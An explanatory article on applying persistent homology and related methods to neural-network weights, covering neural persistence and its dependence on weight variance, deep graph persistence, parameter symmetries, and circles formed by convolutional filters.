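# Topological data analysis and information geometry of neural-network parameters

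## Neural-network parameters and the shape of a set of points

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of points or a graph, including how many separate pieces it has, whether it contains loops, and at what scale those features appear. Information geometry, a branch of statistics, compares two models by how much their predictions differ. Researchers have applied both to the parameters of neural networks, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They hope to learn from the parameters whether a network will do well on new data, how much of its training set it has memorized, and which of its components work together on a computation.

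### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function that applies a sequence of simple steps called layers. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), defines a layer as a map that takes a list of numbers x to σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of biases, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output. Its incoming weights are the corresponding row of W, and its outgoing weights are the corresponding column of the next layer's matrix.

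The rest of this introduction uses one small example. In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) trained networks to sort 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing into ten classes. Each network has 784 inputs, five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 128 and 64 neurons, and ten outputs, which gives it 1,501,770 parameters, counting every weight and bias. Parameter space has one coordinate for each parameter, so a trained network is a single point in a space of about 1.5 million dimensions. The largest networks have trillions of parameters.

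Training moves that point to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent does this by repeating the step w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the parameters, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which reduces the computation per step and makes the path noisy. The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, which a person picks before training starts.

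Gogulapati used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with batches of 256 out of 54,000 pictures. One pass through the data (an epoch) takes about 211 steps, and 100 epochs take about 21,000. The successive points in parameter space form the network's training trajectory. Researchers rarely keep every point, and instead save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at chosen moments. Gogulapati analyzed 22 checkpoints per run: the starting point, one after each of the first ten epochs, and the rest at widening intervals.

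The goal of training is a network that performs well on data it was not trained on. The networks with correct labels reached 99.51% accuracy on their training pictures and 89.39% on test pictures, a generalization gap of about ten percentage points. Gogulapati also shuffled the training labels once, so that they had nothing to do with the pictures, and trained the same architecture on them. Those networks matched 67.94% of the shuffled labels and scored 10.29% on the real task, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Levine recounts a result of Zhang and colleagues that large networks reach zero training error on pure-noise labels, and that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labeling of n points in d dimensions. Parameter count therefore cannot distinguish networks that generalize from those that have only memorized, which is much of the reason for studying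 where in parameter space training ends and what the surrounding region is like.

### Five objects that researchers analyze

A phrase like "the topology of a neural network" is ambiguous because a single training run produces at least five different mathematical objects that it could refer to.

| Object | What it consists of | In Gogulapati's network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight graph | The neurons of two adjacent layers, with each weight as the strength of an edge between them | For the second hidden layer: 1,536 neurons, 524,288 edges |
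| Weight cloud | The incoming weights of each neuron, taken together as one point | For the second hidden layer: 512 points in 1,024 dimensions |
| Training trajectory | The sequence of points in parameter space that training visits | About 21,000 points in 1,501,770 dimensions, with 22 analyzed |
| Loss landscape | The loss as a height above each point of parameter space | One height for every possible setting of the parameters |
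| Predictions as a function of the parameters | The map from a point of parameter space to the function that the network computes there | 1,501,770 numbers in; out comes a rule that turns pictures into ten class scores |

The weight graph and the weight cloud are easy to confuse because they hold the same numbers, but a finding about one need not hold for the other. Suppose two neurons each have incoming weights (5, 0). The graph has two edges of strength 5 and two of strength 0, and the neurons sit at the same point in the cloud. If one neuron's weights change to (0, 5), the list of edge strengths stays the same, but the distance between the neurons in the cloud goes from 0 to about 7.07. A known weakness of one graph-based score is that it depends on the variance of the weights. Gogulapati points out that this is a reason to check the cloud for the same weakness, but that nobody has shown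 the cloud has it.

The topology of activations is a separate subject from the study of parameters. Activations are the values that neurons take when a particular input passes through the network, so their shape depends on which inputs the researcher uses, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. In their survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) found that work on internal representations and activations was the largest of their four categories.

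### Persistent homology, step by step

A finite set of points is a scatter of isolated dots, so strictly speaking it has no shape. Persistent homology gives it one by connecting points that lie within a given distance of each other, repeating this for every distance.

The most common way to build a shape from a set of points is the Vietoris–Rips construction. It places a ball of diameter t around each point and increases t, which is called the scale. When two balls touch, the distance between their centers equals t, and the construction joins the centers with an edge. It fills in a triangle once all three edges are present, a solid tetrahedron once all six are present, and so on in higher dimensions. As t grows, edges and filled triangles are added but never removed.

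At each scale, one can count connected pieces (H0), loops that triangles have not filled in (H1), and enclosed cavities (higher homology). A feature's birth is the scale at which it first appears, and its death is the scale at which it merges into an older feature or is filled in. The barcode shows each feature as a bar from birth to death. The persistence diagram holds the same information but shows each feature as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Total persistence, the sum of the lengths of all finite bars, is a common one-number summary.

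Researchers usually don't know in advance which scale is appropriate, as *The connectivity of Vietoris-Rips complexes of spheres* (2024) explains, so they customarily scan a wide range of scales and trust the features that persist.

Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. At scale 0 each point is a separate piece, so four H0 bars begin. At scale 1 the points 0 and 1 connect, and one bar ends. At scale 2 the point 3 connects to the point 1, and a second bar ends. At scale 3 an edge appears between 0 and 3, which are already in the same piece, so no bar ends. This edge completes a triangle, which fills in at once and leaves no loop. At scale 4 the point 7 connects to the point 3, and a third bar ends. One piece remains, and its bar never ends. The finite bars end at 1, 2 and 4, so total persistence is 7.

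Those three numbers are also the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves in general, not only for points on a line, that n distinct points give n H0 bars, all born at 0, of which one is infinite and the others end at the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree. This is because Kruskal's algorithm builds the tree by going through the possible edges from shortest to longest and keeping an edge only if it connects two pieces that were still separate. *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) matches each edge kept to the end of one bar. The H0 barcode therefore records only n − 1 edge lengths, and it can lose a lot of information about how the points are arranged. For example, points at 0, 2, 3 and 7 give the same H0 barcode as points at 0,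 1, 3 and 7, though no shift or mirror image turns one set into the other.

The four corners of a unit square produce a loop. No points connect until scale 1, when all four sides appear together and three H0 bars end. The sides form a closed ring with nothing filling it, so an H1 bar begins. At scale √2, about 1.414, the diagonals appear, and every triangle among the corners has all its edges. The triangles fill in and the loop disappears, so the H1 barcode is a single bar from 1 to √2.

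In a weight cloud, a bar of this kind represents a ring of neurons, each with incoming weights similar to those of its neighbors in the ring and unlike those of neurons on the far side. Gogulapati warns against reading it as a cycle in the network's wiring. A feed-forward network has no such cycles, because signals only travel forward. H1 also takes far more computation than H0, because it requires triangles. The 1,024 neurons of the first hidden layer have about 178 million possible triangles, compared with 341,376 for the 128 neurons that Gogulapati sampled from it.

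The same method works when something other than distance determines the order in which pieces are added. Ballester and colleagues note that, for a weighted graph, the strongest edges are usually added first. For a height function such as the loss, one can raise a threshold and track the region below it, so that H0 describes the separate valleys and the heights at which they join.

### What stability guarantees

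*Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) proves that a small change in the points causes only a small change in the Vietoris–Rips barcode. Without this stability, persistent homology would be of little use. The argument is simple when the points only move. If no point moves by more than δ, no distance between two points changes by more than 2δ, so every edge and triangle appears at most 2δ earlier or later. One can then pair old bars with new ones so that no endpoint shifts by more than 2δ and any unpaired bar is at most 4δ long. In the line example, moving the point at 3 to 3.1 makes the bars end at 1, 2.1 and 3.9 instead of 1, 2 and 4.

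The full theorem also covers sets with different numbers of points. It measures the change in the barcode by the bottleneck distance, which is the largest endpoint shift under the best possible pairing of bars, where an unpaired bar counts as a shift of half its length. It measures the change in the data by the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which is half the largest difference between corresponding distances when the points of the two sets are matched as well as possible. In the version given by *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024), the bottleneck distance is at most twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance.

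The theorem covers only small, uniform disturbances. A single stray point counts as a large disturbance. Adding a point at 100 to the line example, for instance, creates a new bar that ends at 93. Total persistence adds up many bars, so small shifts in each can produce a large change in the total. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner (2015), in *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations*, point out that the barcode is stable but the link from a bar back to the data is not. In the unit square, the last side to arrive closes the loop, and since the sides tie, the slightest nudge to a corner can change which side that is. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the theorem to identify the neurons responsible for a loop. Bendich and colleagues add that discarding points in sparse regions, a common way of cleaning data, is also unstable.

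The largest gap is that a stable summary may not measure anything useful. For example, a summary that equaled zero for every network would be stable but useless. Gogulapati notes that stability does not imply that a summary measures generalization, or that it stays the same when one rewrites the network's parameters without changing what the network computes. Each topological score therefore needs its own empirical evidence that it tracks something of interest.

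### Two ways to change the parameters and keep the function

A network can compute exactly the same function at many different points in parameter space. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the function, because the next layer receives the same sum with its terms in a different order.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can leave the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. If the neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by c, dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (3, 4), no bias and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 2·ReLU(3x + 4y) to the next layer. With incoming weights (30, 40) and an outgoing weight of 0.2, it contributes 0.2·ReLU(30x + 40y), which is the same for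 every x and y, but its point in the weight cloud has moved from distance 5 to distance 50 from the origin.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, count the redundancy in a network's parameters. A hidden layer of d neurons has d! orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) and d free scale factors, one for each neuron. In Gogulapati's network, the 64-neuron layer alone has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, and the five hidden layers together have 1,984 free scale factors. Deng and colleagues also prove that, among quasianalytic maps (a broad class of smooth maps), only combinations of reordering and rescaling can act on the whole parameter space without changing any network's function.

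Some parameter settings can be changed in further ways without changing the function the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, it outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, yet no rescaling turns one setting into the other. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce such extra symmetries. It also shows that, when the hidden layers are wide enough relative to the input, a region of parameter space with positive volume has none.

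A network's symmetries depend on its architecture. Reordering works for any σ if all neurons in the layer share it. Rescaling fails for smooth functions such as tanh, but flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights works. Attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, have more symmetries than ReLU layers. Zhao and colleagues show that attention scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so one can multiply either matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the other.

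## Neural persistence, a topological score for a layer's weights

Neural persistence summarizes a layer's weight graph as one number, computed from the weights alone. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Neural Persistence* as a measure of a network's structural complexity and as a way to decide when to stop training without a validation set. A later analysis found that, in most layers of a deep network, the score adds little information beyond the variance of the weights, which is much simpler to compute.

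### From a weight matrix to a number

The calculation divides the absolute value of every weight by the largest absolute value in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. These scaled values are the edge strengths in each layer's weight graph, which is bipartite because every edge connects an input to a neuron. The calculation does not use biases.

The filtration adds edges from strongest to weakest, because a large weight means that one neuron strongly influences another. This is Kruskal's algorithm with the order reversed, so the edges that end H0 bars form a maximum spanning tree. A layer with n neurons and m inputs has n + m nodes, so the tree has n + m − 1 edges.

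Every bar begins at 1 and ends at the weight w of the edge that ended it, so its length is 1 − w. One piece never merges into another, and its bar runs from 1 down to 0. Neural persistence combines the lengths as

NP = (1 + Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the tree edges, the 1 in front is the bar that never ends, and p is a number that the researcher picks, usually 2. Strong tree edges give short bars. A high score therefore means that many nodes are attached to the rest of the layer only by weak edges.

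To compare layers of different sizes, Rieck and colleagues divide the score by its largest possible value, (n + m − 1)^(1/p), and then average over the layers. The computation is fast because it consists mostly of sorting the weights. Dividing by the largest weight keeps the score unchanged when all the weights in the network are multiplied by the same number, but rescaling a single ReLU neuron can still change it.

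### The same nine weights in two arrangements

Take a layer with three neurons (the rows) and three inputs (the columns), and place the same nine weights in two ways:

- Concentrated matrix: (1, 0.7, 0.1), (0.9, 0.6, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)
- Spread matrix: (1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.6)

| Weight | Concentrated matrix | Spread matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connects row 1 and column 1 | Connects row 1 and column 1 |
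| 0.9 | Adds row 2 | Adds row 2 |
| 0.8 | Adds row 3 | Adds column 2 |
| 0.7 | Adds column 2 | Adds row 3 |
| 0.6 | Ends no bar: row 2 and column 2 are already in one piece | Adds column 3 and completes the tree |
| 0.1 | Adds column 3 and completes the tree | Ends no bar |

With p = 2, the concentrated matrix has tree edges 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The squared bar lengths are 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which sum to 0.95, so the score is √1.95, or about 1.40. The spread matrix has 0.6 in its tree instead of 0.1, so its squared lengths sum to 0.30 and its score is √1.30, or about 1.14.

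The difference comes from spatial concentration, meaning whether the large weights share a few rows or columns. In the concentrated matrix, all three neurons depend most on input 1, and no neuron gives input 3 a weight above 0.1. Input 3 can therefore join the tree only through a weak edge, which produces a long bar. Reordering the rows or columns, for example by swapping two neurons, does not change the score.

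### What Rieck and colleagues reported

The simplest experiment used perceptrons, networks with a single weight matrix, on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Trained perceptrons had clearly different scores from random matrices, while perceptrons whose training had diverged scored about the same as random Gaussian matrices. Rieck and colleagues also deliberately trained some perceptrons with a learning rate too small for training to converge, which left their accuracy between 38% and 65% instead of about 91%. Neural persistence distinguished these from the properly trained perceptrons, but the clustering coefficient, a standard graph statistic, did not.

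The next experiment used networks with two hidden layers of 650 neurons each, with 50 runs per training method. Some runs used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values over the current batch, and others used dropout, which here switched off a random half of the neurons during training. Both are standard good practice, and both raised the average neural persistence on MNIST. Dropout raised it more, and the training methods ranked in the same order by test accuracy.

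A network that trains for too long can overfit, meaning it fits accidents of the training examples and does worse on new ones. The usual safeguard is to hold back some examples as a validation set and stop once the loss on them has not improved for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience. Rieck and colleagues proposed tracking neural persistence instead of validation loss, and stopping when it no longer rises. They tried 625 combinations of patience and starting epoch on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing pictures that Gogulapati also used. On average, their rule stopped training half an epoch earlier than the validation-loss rule, and accuracy was 0.08% lower.

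A rule of this kind is most useful when data are scarce or unreliable, since the validation examples can be used for training instead. With small training sets, neural persistence stopped training later than validation loss did, and test accuracy was slightly better. When Rieck and colleagues shuffled most of the labels, including those in the validation set, validation loss stopped training late or not at all, and the networks overfit. Neural persistence still stopped training at a reasonable time.

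Rieck and colleagues also reported several failures. They started networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons at scores of either about 0.90 or about 0.38, and both groups reached similar accuracies. Among the high-starting networks that ended with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from 9.8% to 86.3%. A high score therefore does not indicate a good network, and the stopping rule can only rely on the score leveling off. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs that their fully connected networks did not reliably learn, the score often rose slowly without a clear plateau, and under some settings the rule stopped training up to 15 epochs later than validation loss would have. The rule did worse on a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and lowered its accuracy by up to 4%.

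Rieck and colleagues did check whether a simpler statistic could replace neural persistence in the stopping rule. They tried the p-norm of all the weights (for p = 2, the square root of the sum of their squares), and it never triggered the rule. They took this as a sign that neural persistence captures information that would otherwise stay hidden among the weights. But the check ruled out only the p-norm, and another simple statistic, such as variance, might still work.

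### How weight variance moves the score

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) began with the spanning tree. The strongest edge at any node must belong to the tree because it is the first edge to reach that node, so the largest entry in every row and column of the weight matrix is a tree edge. In both example matrices, these maxima make up the whole tree. The spread matrix has row maxima 1, 0.9 and 0.7 and column maxima 1, 0.8 and 0.6. These are its five tree edges, since the edge with weight 1 is both a row and a column maximum.

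Larger matrices can have tree edges that are not the maximum of any row or column, so Girrbach and colleagues proved bounds instead of an exact formula. Their lower bound treats every node as if it joined through its strongest edge:

L = (Σ over rows (1 − row maximum)^p + Σ over columns (1 − column maximum)^p)^(1/p).

The upper bound gives weight 0 to any tree edge that the maxima do not determine. On 10,000 synthetic matrices, the lower bound was off by about 1% on average and the upper bound by about 13%. The lower bound is close enough to the score that changing the row and column maxima will change the score.

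Neural persistence depends on concentration, as the two arrangements showed, but also on the spread of the weights relative to the largest one. If the largest weight in the spread matrix doubles from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, dividing by the new maximum halves every other value, so the tree edges become 1, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. The score rises from 1.14 to 1.60, while the variance of the nine scaled weights falls from 0.132 to 0.086. This change to one weight moves the score more than the change of arrangement did. In trained networks too, the mean and variance of the scaled weights tend to fall together, so lower variance goes with higher neural persistence.

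### Shuffling the weights

A trained network's score could reflect either the variance of its weights or the concentration of large weights in particular rows or columns. To separate the two, Girrbach and colleagues used a null model in which they randomly shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the same values, and therefore the same variance, but destroys any such concentration. If the score barely changes, the arrangement of the weights contributed little to it.

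The null model can be computed exactly for the nine example weights. In 64% of all arrangements, the five large weights form a tree and the score is 1.14. In the others, four of them form a ring, a weight of 0.1 completes the tree, and the score is about 1.40 or 1.42. The average over all arrangements is 1.23. A random arrangement usually gives 1.14, so a score of 1.40 is some evidence of concentration.

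Girrbach and colleagues trained networks with two, three or four weight matrices, four hidden sizes from 50 to 650 neurons, and either ReLU or tanh. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits. They trained 20 networks for each combination, giving 1,440 deep networks, plus 20 linear classifiers (single-matrix networks) per dataset. They compared scores before and after shuffling with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples.

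In linear classifiers, shuffling changed the scores strongly on all three datasets, with p-values far below one in a million. This makes sense because each column belongs to one pixel, and some pixels are much more informative than others. The change was smallest on Fashion-MNIST, possibly because more pixels are informative for clothes than for digits and letters.

The deep networks required 216 tests, one for each layer of each combination. The tests found a difference in 60 of the 72 cases for the first layer, which takes the pixels as input, and in none of the 144 cases for the later layers.

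With only 20 networks per group, the test could miss a real difference. It also treats the original and shuffled scores as independent, although each shuffled matrix contains the same weights as its original, and ignoring this pairing makes small effects harder to detect. The sizes of the changes are better evidence. In later layers, shuffling mostly changed the normalized score by less than 0.02, about as much as changing the random initialization does. Any effect of concentration there is too small to help compare two networks.

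### How much of the score variance accounts for

Shuffling shows that a later layer's score depends on the values of its weights and hardly at all on their positions, but it does not show which property of those values matters. Girrbach and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to neural persistence against the logarithm of the weight variance. For linear classifiers, the line accounted for about 99% of the variation in the score (R²) on each dataset. These classifiers do have spatial structure, but their large weights fall in much the same places in every run on a given dataset, so the runs differ mainly in variance.

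For deep networks the relationship is also roughly linear. Within each combination of dataset, activation function and size, R² across the 20 runs lay between 93.3% and 99.9%. But the line shifts with the size of the matrices, so no single line fits all networks. For weights drawn from a fixed distribution, the normalized score falls as the matrix grows, because each row and column of a larger matrix is more likely to contain a strong weight. The normalization by Rieck and colleagues, which was meant to make layers of different sizes comparable, therefore does not fully succeed.

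A regression on trained networks cannot by itself show that variance drives the score, because training could change both. With synthetic matrices, Girrbach and colleagues could set the spread and concentration of the weights separately. At each of three matrix sizes, log-variance and a measure of concentration together accounted for about 89% of the variation in the score. Other properties of the weight distribution probably explain some of the remainder.

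Together, the bounds, the shuffling and the regressions are strong evidence against reading neural persistence as a measure of structure in the later layers of these networks. This evidence is limited to fully connected networks with at most four weight matrices, trained on small grayscale images.

### Variance as a stopping rule

If neural persistence mostly reflects the variance of the weights, then variance should also work as a stopping rule. Girrbach and colleagues tested this by running Rieck and colleagues' early-stopping procedure with each quantity, for up to 40 epochs and with many settings of patience and starting epoch. Depending on the dataset, training stopped 1.3 to 2.3 epochs later with variance than with neural persistence, and test accuracy was higher by at most 0.02 percentage points. Both rules gave accuracy 0.03 to 0.2 points higher than validation error did. So parameters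 alone can give a workable signal that training has stabilized, at least on these datasets, but computing a spanning tree does not improve that signal.

Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original stopping results, despite contacting Rieck and colleagues and using their code. In the new experiments, neural persistence stopped training earlier than validation error did on EMNIST but later on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They suspect differences in the trained models, such as hyperparameters. The learning rate may be one such difference. They give it as 0.003 and say Rieck and colleagues used the same value, but the tables in the original paper list 0.0003 for the same optimizer. Unless one of these is a misprint, the learning rates differed by a factor of ten.

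In the dropout and batch normalization experiments on MNIST, neural persistence again separated the three ways of training, and variance did so about equally well. On Fashion-MNIST, neither quantity clearly separated them, and Girrbach and colleagues believe the original finding is an artifact of MNIST. This weakens the claim that neural persistence reflects good training practice in general.

### Deep graph persistence

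Averaging layer scores also ignores how the layers connect. A strong edge into a neuron has little effect on the output if all the edges out of that neuron are weak. Girrbach and colleagues designed a replacement, deep graph persistence, to address both this problem and the dependence on variance.

Their method first standardizes each layer by subtracting the mean of its weights and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes absolute values and divides by the largest one in the network, as before. Each path from a network input to an output has the strength of its weakest edge, and each input–output pair receives the strength of its strongest path. For example, suppose an input can reach an output through either of two hidden neurons. One path has edges of 0.9 and 0.2, and the other has edges of 0.5 and 0.6. The paths have strengths 0.2 and 0.5, so the pair receives 0.5, even though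 the strongest edge lies on the weaker path.

These values form one matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output, and the spanning-tree formula for neural persistence applies to that matrix. For Gogulapati's clothing network, the matrix would have 784 rows and 10 columns regardless of the size of the hidden layers, and the tree would have 793 edges.

The new score no longer follows the variance of the weights. Girrbach and colleagues found no consistent correlation between the two during training and no visible trend in finished networks. But the new score was no better for deciding when to stop training. Using it gave test accuracies that differed by less than 0.01 percentage points from those obtained with neural persistence and by less than 0.02 from those obtained with variance. They concluded that judging generalization, or even convergence, from parameters alone remains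 difficult.

They had more success with covariate shift, which occurs when new inputs differ systematically from the training inputs, for instance because a camera has become noisy. They multiplied each weight by its input value when the network processes a given picture, so the result depends on activations as well as weights. For each picture, they sorted the tree weights into a list and measured the list's distance from the average list for each class, computed from 1,000 labeled training pictures. They then used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to compare a batch of new pictures with a batch of clean ones.

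On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and batches of 100 images, deep graph persistence detected the corruption 50.9% of the time. Topological uncertainty, an earlier method that averages layer-by-layer spanning trees, detected it 31.3% of the time, and a test on the network's output probabilities detected it 18.9% of the time. False alarms stayed below 2.5% for both topological methods in every setting. When random pixels were blacked out on MNIST, however, deep graph persistence detected 58.1% of batches, while the test on output probabilities detected 66.8%. Deep graph persistence also detected subtler changes, such as rotation and zoom, less well than the competing methods.

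Much of the improvement comes from standardizing the layers. On MNIST with Gaussian noise and batches of 100, topological uncertainty detected 37.2% of corrupted batches. Standardizing the layers, with no other change, raised this to 75.1%. The full method, which also uses paths through the network, reached 79.2%, only about four points more. Using paths without standardizing gave 67.7%, so either change helps considerably on its own.

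### Later uses

Researchers have used neural persistence for more than stopping rules. Girrbach and colleagues mention that Balwani and Krzyston (2022) used it to derive bounds on how many units one can prune, or remove, from a trained network. More recent work on stopping without a validation set uses activations instead of weights. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) describes a rule by Zhang and Lin (2024) that builds a graph from correlations between neurons' activations and uses the graph's loops to measure complexity. That rule requires running inputs through the network, but they don't have to be held-out examples.

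*Non-negative Matrix Factorisation with Topological Regularisation* (2026) uses the spanning-tree formula outside neural networks. It shows that the squared lengths of the finite H0 bars add up to the sum of (1 − w)² over a maximum spanning tree, which is the sum inside neural persistence for p = 2. The paper uses this result in a term that is largest when the tree edges have weight 1 and all other edges have weight 0. Here the researcher uses the formula to specify the kind of graph they want, so it does not have to predict generalization.

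The controls in Girrbach and colleagues' analysis may be its lasting contribution to work on network weights. Gogulapati analyzed clouds of weight vectors both unscaled and with each neuron's weights scaled to length 1, and compared the topological summaries with ordinary statistics such as weight norms and singular values.

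## The shape of the cloud formed by filters and neurons

In the weight cloud, each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights. Neurons with similar weights respond to similar inputs, so a shape in the cloud would describe how a layer's features relate to one another. There is good evidence that small image filters form a shape, and mixed evidence that such shapes reflect what the network learned. So far there is no evidence that they add information beyond ordinary statistics such as weight norms and singular values (which measure how far the cloud stretches in each of its main directions).

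### Filters as points

The filters of a convolutional layer are small grids of weights. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights, so it is a point in nine dimensions. When the input has several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph, the layer has a separate grid for each channel, and each grid counts as its own point.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, studied clouds of this kind. They subtracted the mean from each filter's nine weights and scaled the result to a standard length, leaving only the filter's pattern of light and dark. The scaling also removes differences caused by ReLU rescaling. Since a single network may have only 64 filters in its first layer, they pooled filters from up to 100 networks.

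Earlier work on photographs suggested what shape to look for. In a companion paper, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018), in *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, recount that Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008) analyzed high-contrast 3-by-3 patches of natural images. The most common patches lay near a circle, which the following formula describes:

f(x, y) = x cos θ + y sin θ,

where x and y take the values −1, 0 and 1 across the grid. At θ = 0 the three columns have values −1, 0 and 1, so the patch is dark on the left and light on the right, which is a vertical edge. At 90° the edge is horizontal, and at 180° the vertical edge returns with light and dark exchanged. Position on this primary circle is therefore the direction of an edge, and a layer whose filters fill the circle can detect edges in every direction.

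With other density settings, the image patches also included lines. Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, give a formula that covers both patterns:

F(x, y) = sin θ₂ · t + cos θ₂ · (2t² − 1), where t = x cos θ₁ + y sin θ₁.

The angle θ₁ sets the direction and θ₂ sets the pattern. At θ₂ = 90° the pattern is an edge, and at θ₂ = 0 it is a dark line with light on both sides. Replacing θ₁ with θ₁ + 180° and θ₂ with −θ₂ gives the same pattern. The ends of the surface therefore join with θ₂ reversed, which makes it a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. Without the reversal, the two angles would trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

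Researchers can distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle by running persistent homology twice, once with arithmetic modulo 2 and once modulo 3. Both surfaces give two loops and one cavity modulo 2. Modulo 3, the torus gives the same result, but the Klein bottle gives one loop and no cavity. Beketov and Snopov found the Klein bottle's pattern in 500 filters sampled from the formula. This confirms the shape of the formula's output, not of trained filters. In trained networks, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report circles, which would fit on a Klein bottle but do not show that the filters form one.

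### Circles in trained filters and the density threshold

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained 100 networks on MNIST to about 99% accuracy and collected their 6,400 first-layer filters. They measured the distance from each filter to its 200th-nearest neighbor and kept the 30% with the smallest distances. These 1,920 filters gave one long H1 bar, and the average filters around the loop were edges at successive angles. They found the same loop in networks with other layer sizes.

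Filters from sparse regions were discarded because a few unusual filters can hide a circle formed by thousands of others. The unit square from the introduction shows how this happens. Its four corners give a loop that lasts from scale 1 to about 1.414. A fifth point at the center would connect to every corner at scale 0.707. When the sides appear at scale 1, each would then complete a triangle with the center and fill in immediately, so the loop would never appear.

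The threshold also gives the researcher a lot of influence over the result, since removing points from the middle of a cloud can expose a ring. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used different settings for different clouds:

| Cloud | Filters | Share kept (neighbor used) | Reported shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 6,400 | 30% (200th) | One circle |
| MNIST, second layer | 204,800 | 10% (10th) | A very weak circle |
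| CIFAR-10 in grayscale, first layer | 6,400 | 50% (200th) | Five clusters, no significant circle |
| CIFAR-10 in grayscale, second layer | 204,800 | 10% (15th) | One circle |
| CIFAR-10 in color, first layer | 11,520 | 14% (200th) | One circle |
| CIFAR-10 in color, first layer | 11,520 | 35% (100th) | Three circles |

The last two rows describe filters from the same kind of network after the same amount of training. The looser setting adds two secondary circles, each of which runs from edges to lines and back and crosses the primary circle twice. The two results are compatible if edge filters are the most common and line filters are somewhat rarer. But the number of circles then depends on both the filters and the threshold, so a result at one threshold describes the filters only partially.

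Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, object that the 2018 work relied on visual inspection of barcodes at checkpoints chosen afterwards and had no criterion for telling a real loop from sampling noise. They retrained 100 networks on MNIST and 60 on color CIFAR-10, computing barcodes every 100 training steps. Their criterion uses each bar's share of total persistence. A barcode is dispersed when several bars each hold a substantial share, and condensed when a few bars hold nearly all of it.

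On MNIST, one first-layer loop stood out from about step 300, and a second joined it from step 6,000. On CIFAR-10, the dominant loop became clear only around step 10,000, when test accuracy leveled off. This supports the claim that the first-layer circle is real and that training produces it. But the second layer on MNIST started with one dominant loop and developed several as accuracy rose, so a single dominant loop is not a general sign of learning.

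The new criterion removes only some of the subjectivity. The procedure chooses its cutoffs using the same barcodes it classifies, aiming to separate the two regimes widely and leave few barcodes unclassified. It also uses the density settings from 2018, so it does not test whether the circle still appears with a different threshold.

### Does the circle help a network generalize?

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson tested the circle's usefulness by building it into networks. They trained networks on MNIST with the first layer fixed to ideal edge filters spaced around the circle, fixed to random filters, or trained normally. All reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. When tested on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the networks averaged 28% accuracy with the circle, 12% with random filters and 11% with normal training, over three runs each.

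This experiment changes the filters directly, so it is stronger evidence that they affect generalization than a correlation would be. Still, 28% is poor for a ten-class task, and the gain might come just from having edge filters. A network with edge filters at only a few angles would have been a useful control, since those filters would not form a full circle.

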